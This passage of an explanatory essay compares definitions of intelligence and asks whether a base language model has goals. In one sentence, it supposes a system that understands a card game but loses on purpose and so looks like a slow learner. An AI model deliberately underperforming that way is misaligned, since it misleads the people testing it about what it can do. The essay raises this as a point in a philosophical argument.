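where $H(S)$ is the length of $S$, and $H(S \mid T)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it can use $T$ for free. If $S$ takes 200 bits from scratch but only 50 bits with the help of $T$, the difficulty is 0.25. If $T$ already passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

Several parts of this scheme involve objectives. Every task includes a function that scores the system's responses, and the tester decides how much each task is worth, a choice Chollet calls subjective. He also assumes the system aims to do well, but says he does "not attempt to model why" it should. A program that understood the card game and lost on purpose would therefore look like a slow learner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Chollet's definition as independent of whether a system sets its own goals.

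For a base model, the result depends on what counts as the learner. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains networks to play games, and the trained network is only a skill program. By analogy, the base model is a skill program and any intelligence belongs to the pretraining procedure, which is an inefficient learner if it needs trillions of tokens.

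But suppose a user puts three solved examples of an unfamiliar puzzle in the prompt, and the frozen model then solves a fourth. We could call the model the learner, and the model together with the examples the skill program. On this description, a base model can acquire skills quickly, but everything it learned in pretraining counts as prior knowledge. A person starts with much less of that knowledge, so it is hard to compare the two fairly.

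*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, but he offers this as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has to use its experience to act without all the facts or time it needs. Wang notes that most people don't call a program that sorts a list intelligent, however useful it is. His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that people learn most of their solutions to problems, so their answer to the same problem often changes over time.

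The short definition doesn't mention goals, but the book defines intelligence as the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". The word "its" brings this close to the possession reading of McCarthy's definition, under which an intelligent system must have goals.

Even the short definition needs some standard of success, because adaptation is change that makes something go better. Flowing water changes the shape of a riverbed, but we wouldn't say the riverbed is adapting, because no shape is better for it than any other.

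A base model constantly has too little information, because the start of a text rarely determines how it will continue. But its weights don't change during use, so it can adapt to new information only within a context. By Wang's definition, it is at best only partly intelligent, and it is also unclear what goals it would be adapting to achieve.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge is a key mark of intelligence, but argue that success at tasks should count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might exclude.

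A "Resilient Expert" has enough knowledge and backup methods that it rarely runs out of options. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of their speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something very impressive but copes badly with uncertainty, like a brilliant composer who can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Crosby and Shevlin add that most people are Fragile Geniuses, because they would struggle to find food or build shelter without modern technology and culture.

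Language models do better if success at difficult tasks counts for more. A base model that correctly continues a half-finished proof has done something difficult, even if it needs people to supply the prompt and run the software. But Crosby and Shevlin's examples don't show that goals are unnecessary. Their composer wants to write symphonies, and they define a Fragile Genius partly as specialising towards an impressive or complex goal.

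Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, also wants a wider definition than Wang's, but of the field of AI rather than of intelligence. A research field can include work on systems that nobody considers intelligent, so a wider definition of the field wouldn't settle whether a base model is intelligent.

### Prediction and compression

Some people equate intelligence with prediction, or with compression, which means storing the same information in less space. The two are closely connected, because anyone who can predict a text well can also compress it.

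Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and both know that a message begins with "the". The sender wants to transmit the rest, "cat sat down". At each position the model gives both of them the same probabilities, so they can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The best code length for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. For instance, if four tokens are equally likely, the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 take two bits each.

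| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| down | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 2.30 | 3.32 |

The last two columns give the same quantity in different units, since a nat is about 1.44 bits. A code can't use a third of a bit for one token, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole message at once and adds at most about two bits in total. If training raises the probability of "cat" to 0.4, the total falls to 2.64 bits. A model that gave the same probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would need about 47 bits. Pretraining therefore makes a base model better at compressing text, even if no one uses it for that.

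This leaves out the size of the model. If a model shrinks a gigabyte of text to a tenth of that but its weights take up 20 gigabytes, sending both takes much more data than sending the original text. Instead, the sender and receiver could start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way after each token. The sender then transmits only the codes and a short training program. The total length of the codes is the sum of the losses during training, so the shortest message comes from a network that predicts well early on. Measured this way, compression depends on how quickly a system learns, which makes the measure close to Chollet's definition.

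On this account, the only objective is accurate prediction. Somebody chooses the text and counts the bits, and all bits count equally. Predicting where a careless writer will leave out a comma can save as many bits as predicting the conclusion of a proof. Success doesn't depend on any outcome in the world, so a base model can be highly intelligent without a substantive goal. Critics may find this account too generous, because it implies that an ordinary file compression program also has a little intelligence.

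Chollet rejects the idea that generalising is the same as compressing past behaviour. The shortest program that would have been best in the past omits whatever it didn't need then, and some of that may be useful later. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner trains only in flats without stairs. The shortest program that cleans those flats perfectly has no instructions for detecting an edge, because they would make it longer, so the robot will fall if it is later used near a staircase.

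This is a good objection to judging a system by how briefly it can summarise its training. It is weaker against judging a model by its predictions on new text, because a model that discarded something useful would predict the new text worse. But the tester still has to choose new text that differs enough from the training text.

### Predictions that action makes true

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses prediction to explain both perception and action. A woman who expects her cup to be full and finds it empty can correct the error by changing her mind or by refilling the cup. According to the theory, animals do both all the time, and their preferences are a kind of prediction.

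*Active Inference* (2026) explains that such an agent has prior probabilities that favour particular sensory states, where a reinforcement learning agent would have rewards. An agent that prefers to be warm assigns a high prior probability to being warm. According to *Learned uncertainty*, a paper on anxiety, an outcome that differs from the preferred one then counts as surprising, and the agent picks actions by how much surprise it expects from them. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that the agent works out what it would most probably have done if it had reached its goal, rather than what it must do to reach it.

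*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) specifies an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. It scores actions by their expected free energy. If the agent can always see which state it is in, this reduces to

$$G(a) = \sum_s Q(s \mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(s \mid a)}{P(s)}$$

where $Q(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent predicts for state $s$ after action $a$, and $P(s)$ is the probability that its preferences give to that state. A lower score is better. The score is zero if the predicted probabilities match the preferred ones exactly.

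Suppose the agent is in a cold room, and its preferences give being warm a probability of 0.9 and being cold 0.1.

| Action | Predicted chance of being warm | $G$ if it prefers warmth (0.9) | $G$ if it prefers cold (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.363 | 0.044 |
| Light a fire | 0.8 | 0.044 | 1.363 |
| Turn on a reliable radiator | 1.0 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

Two agents can make the same predictions about what each action will do and still act differently. An agent that prefers warmth lights the fire, while one that prefers cold does nothing. Only the preference model explains this difference, so the objective is in the preference model.

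The agent that prefers warmth chooses the fire even though the radiator is certain to work, because it is trying to match a 0.9 probability of warmth and the fire comes closer. If the designer raises the preference for warmth to 0.99, the radiator scores 0.010 and the fire 0.429. The lower score wins, so the agent turns on the radiator. Pretraining also favours matching probabilities, in this case the frequencies in a text.

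An agent also has to keep its preferences in the face of evidence that would change its ordinary predictions. After a morning in a cold room, the agent has good reason to expect more cold, but if it changed its preferences to fit, it would stop lighting fires. So a preference is still a goal even if we call it a prediction. *Active Inference* accepts this and says that preferences encode what the agent wants. It presents this as an answer to the worry that a purely predictive theory leaves a "desert landscape" without desires.

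The same point answers the well-known objection that an animal trying to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. Under the animal's preferences, being fed has a high probability, so starving in the dark would be very surprising.

A base model has something like the prediction model, at least for text, but not the preference model. All of its probabilities come from its training text, and further training on different text would change any of them. None of them specifies an outcome that the model acts to bring about.

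### What do passive text models lack?

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that this difference affects understanding as well as goals. They accept that brains and generative AI both rely on models that can generate what they predict. But an animal uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to capture and control how the animal's actions change what it senses. Animals can also constantly test their models by intervening in the world. They think this is essential for genuine understanding, and that passive models lack such understanding.

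During pretraining, a base model can't choose the experiment that would resolve its own uncertainty. Someone who only records a barometer and the weather will find that low readings come before storms. If she pushes the needle down by hand and no storm follows, she learns that the barometer doesn't cause the weather. A model that saw only the records couldn't rule out that it does. A language model also has evidence about interventions, though, because people write about what happened when they intervened.

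Another part is about what matters to the system. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) summarises Pezzulo and colleagues as saying that animals' experience gives them "a sense of mattering", on which their later knowledge rests. Food matters to an animal because it must eat to stay alive, whereas a base model has no condition of its own that it must maintain. This is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the model, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model understands a proof, since a person can understand a proof she doesn't care about.

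Kulveit and colleagues think language models differ from living things mostly in degree. They compare a model in pretraining to someone whose only experience is overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. Such a person would find it hard to tell news from fiction, which they suggest helps explain why language models make things up.

They also count a language model's outputs as actions. Its text appears on web pages, users carry out the plans it writes, and some of the results end up in later training data. They think a language model mainly lacks a fast loop from its actions back to what it perceives. Developers could speed up this loop by training new models on old models' text, by fine-tuning on conversations with users, or by updating a model continuously. OpenAI's account of its training text suggests that the company already does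 the first two to some extent.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop would naturally lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. This doesn't follow from the loop alone, since the newspaper that retrained its festival forecasts had such a loop and never learned to make its forecasts come true. An active inference agent chooses actions by comparing their expected effects. A language model that only retrains on the results of its past outputs doesn't make that comparison, so it would need further training or selection before it started trying to make its predictions come true.

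### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in Nature, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models are generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they use a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

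According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they require breadth across many domains and depth within them, and they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest level includes adequate conversation, and the middle one includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make either. They conclude that the leading models have reached the lower two levels.

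They accept much of what Sutton says about goals. They agree that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a language model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. On this view, the person asking supplies the goal, but the oracle must still meet a standard of accuracy.

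The comparison to an oracle fits a post-trained assistant better than a base model, because a fairly stable tendency to answer questions accurately usually depends on post-training. So the oracle may have no goals of its own about the world but still have a learned goal of answering correctly.

Chen and colleagues also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but Chollet would say that the example compares only their skill, and that the faster learner would probably do better at a game neither had played.

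In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He complains that Chen and colleagues deny this without much argument. They also dismiss the idea that intelligence requires a body, and mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated mostly through text and synthesised speech. Conner replies that the reason for requiring a body is that intelligence needs feedback from an environment. Hawking received plenty of such feedback, so he isn't a counterexample to that claim.

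Another commenter, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour. He brings up the giant table of replies to every possible conversation, which he says nobody would call intelligent. He accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but says we also know they are people with human brains. We can't rely on that knowledge when a computer produces the same words.

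Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in Nature, and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In it, they argue that high benchmark scores don't establish general intelligence, because developers can train for the tests and very different processes can produce similar answers. They also say language models "lack persistent goals" and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work.

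They present autonomous goal-directed behaviour as one of the original standards for general intelligence, citing Legg and Hutter among others. But Legg and Hutter's measure takes its goals from the environments, so it supports only their claim that general intelligence requires success in many environments, not their claim that it requires autonomy.

Other replies are about the inner workings of people and machines. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, links to his letter in Nature and argues that not knowing in detail how people think doesn't mean we don't know how the systems we built work. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of.

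### What each definition implies for a base model

| Account | Where the objective is | What follows for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, possession reading | In the system | Not intelligent, except perhaps while a prompt gives it a goal |
| McCarthy, ability reading | In whatever task somebody sets | Somewhat intelligent, as far as prompts can get it to achieve goals |
| Legg and Hutter | In the environments' rewards | Has a score above zero if its continuations earn some reward |
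| Chollet | In the scoring of tasks, plus an assumption that the system tries to do well | A product of an inefficient learner, or a learner itself if learning from a prompt counts |
| Wang | In the system's own goals | Partial at best, because it adapts only within a context |
| Crosby and Shevlin | Partly in the system, partly in the tasks | Better than on Wang's definition, because success at hard tasks counts |
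| Prediction or compression | In the measure of accuracy | Highly intelligent |
| Active inference | In preferences about the agent's own states | Predicts but doesn't act for a preferred outcome; an atypical agent, according to Kulveit and colleagues |
| Chen and colleagues | In the question somebody asks | Doubtful, because it doesn't answer reliably; their claim is about current assistants and agents |

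### How much of the dispute is about words?

Avoiding the word "intelligent" can show what people still disagree about. Sutton and Chen's group would both agree that current models don't set their own goals, and that people can give them at least some. Whether that makes the models intelligent is then largely a question of how to define the word.

There can still be good reasons to choose one definition over another. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher adopts to guide a project. He thinks a good working definition should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a clear boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. A laboratory that adopted the possession reading would try to build agents that learn from their own experience, while one that equated intelligence with compression would work on better prediction.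 If the agents turned out to be far more capable, that would be a good reason to prefer Sutton's definition as a guide to research, but it wouldn't show that anyone who called a good predictor intelligent was misusing the word.

Even if everyone adopted the same definition of intelligence, people would still disagree about how well a model with frozen weights can adapt to something really new. To test this, researchers could give a frozen model and one that keeps updating its weights the same unfamiliar tasks and the same amount of practice, then compare how quickly they improve. Sutton expects the frozen model to fall behind.

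Researchers could also test whether reading about other people's experiments can replace doing one's own. They might train two copies of a model on the same text, let one run experiments in a simulated laboratory, and give the other written reports of an equal number of experiments that someone else chose. If the copy that chose its own experiments did much better with new equipment, that would support Pezzulo and colleagues' view of the value of action as evidence, though it wouldn't settle whether anything matters to either copy.

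Maudlin's objection is partly about words, since people could agree to call the giant table intelligent. But they would still have to decide how far a machine's good answers are evidence that it works things out and will handle new kinds of questions. Agreeing on a definition of intelligence also wouldn't settle whether a base model has learned goals. Someone who thinks intelligence needs no goals still has to answer that question before predicting what the model will do when given tools.
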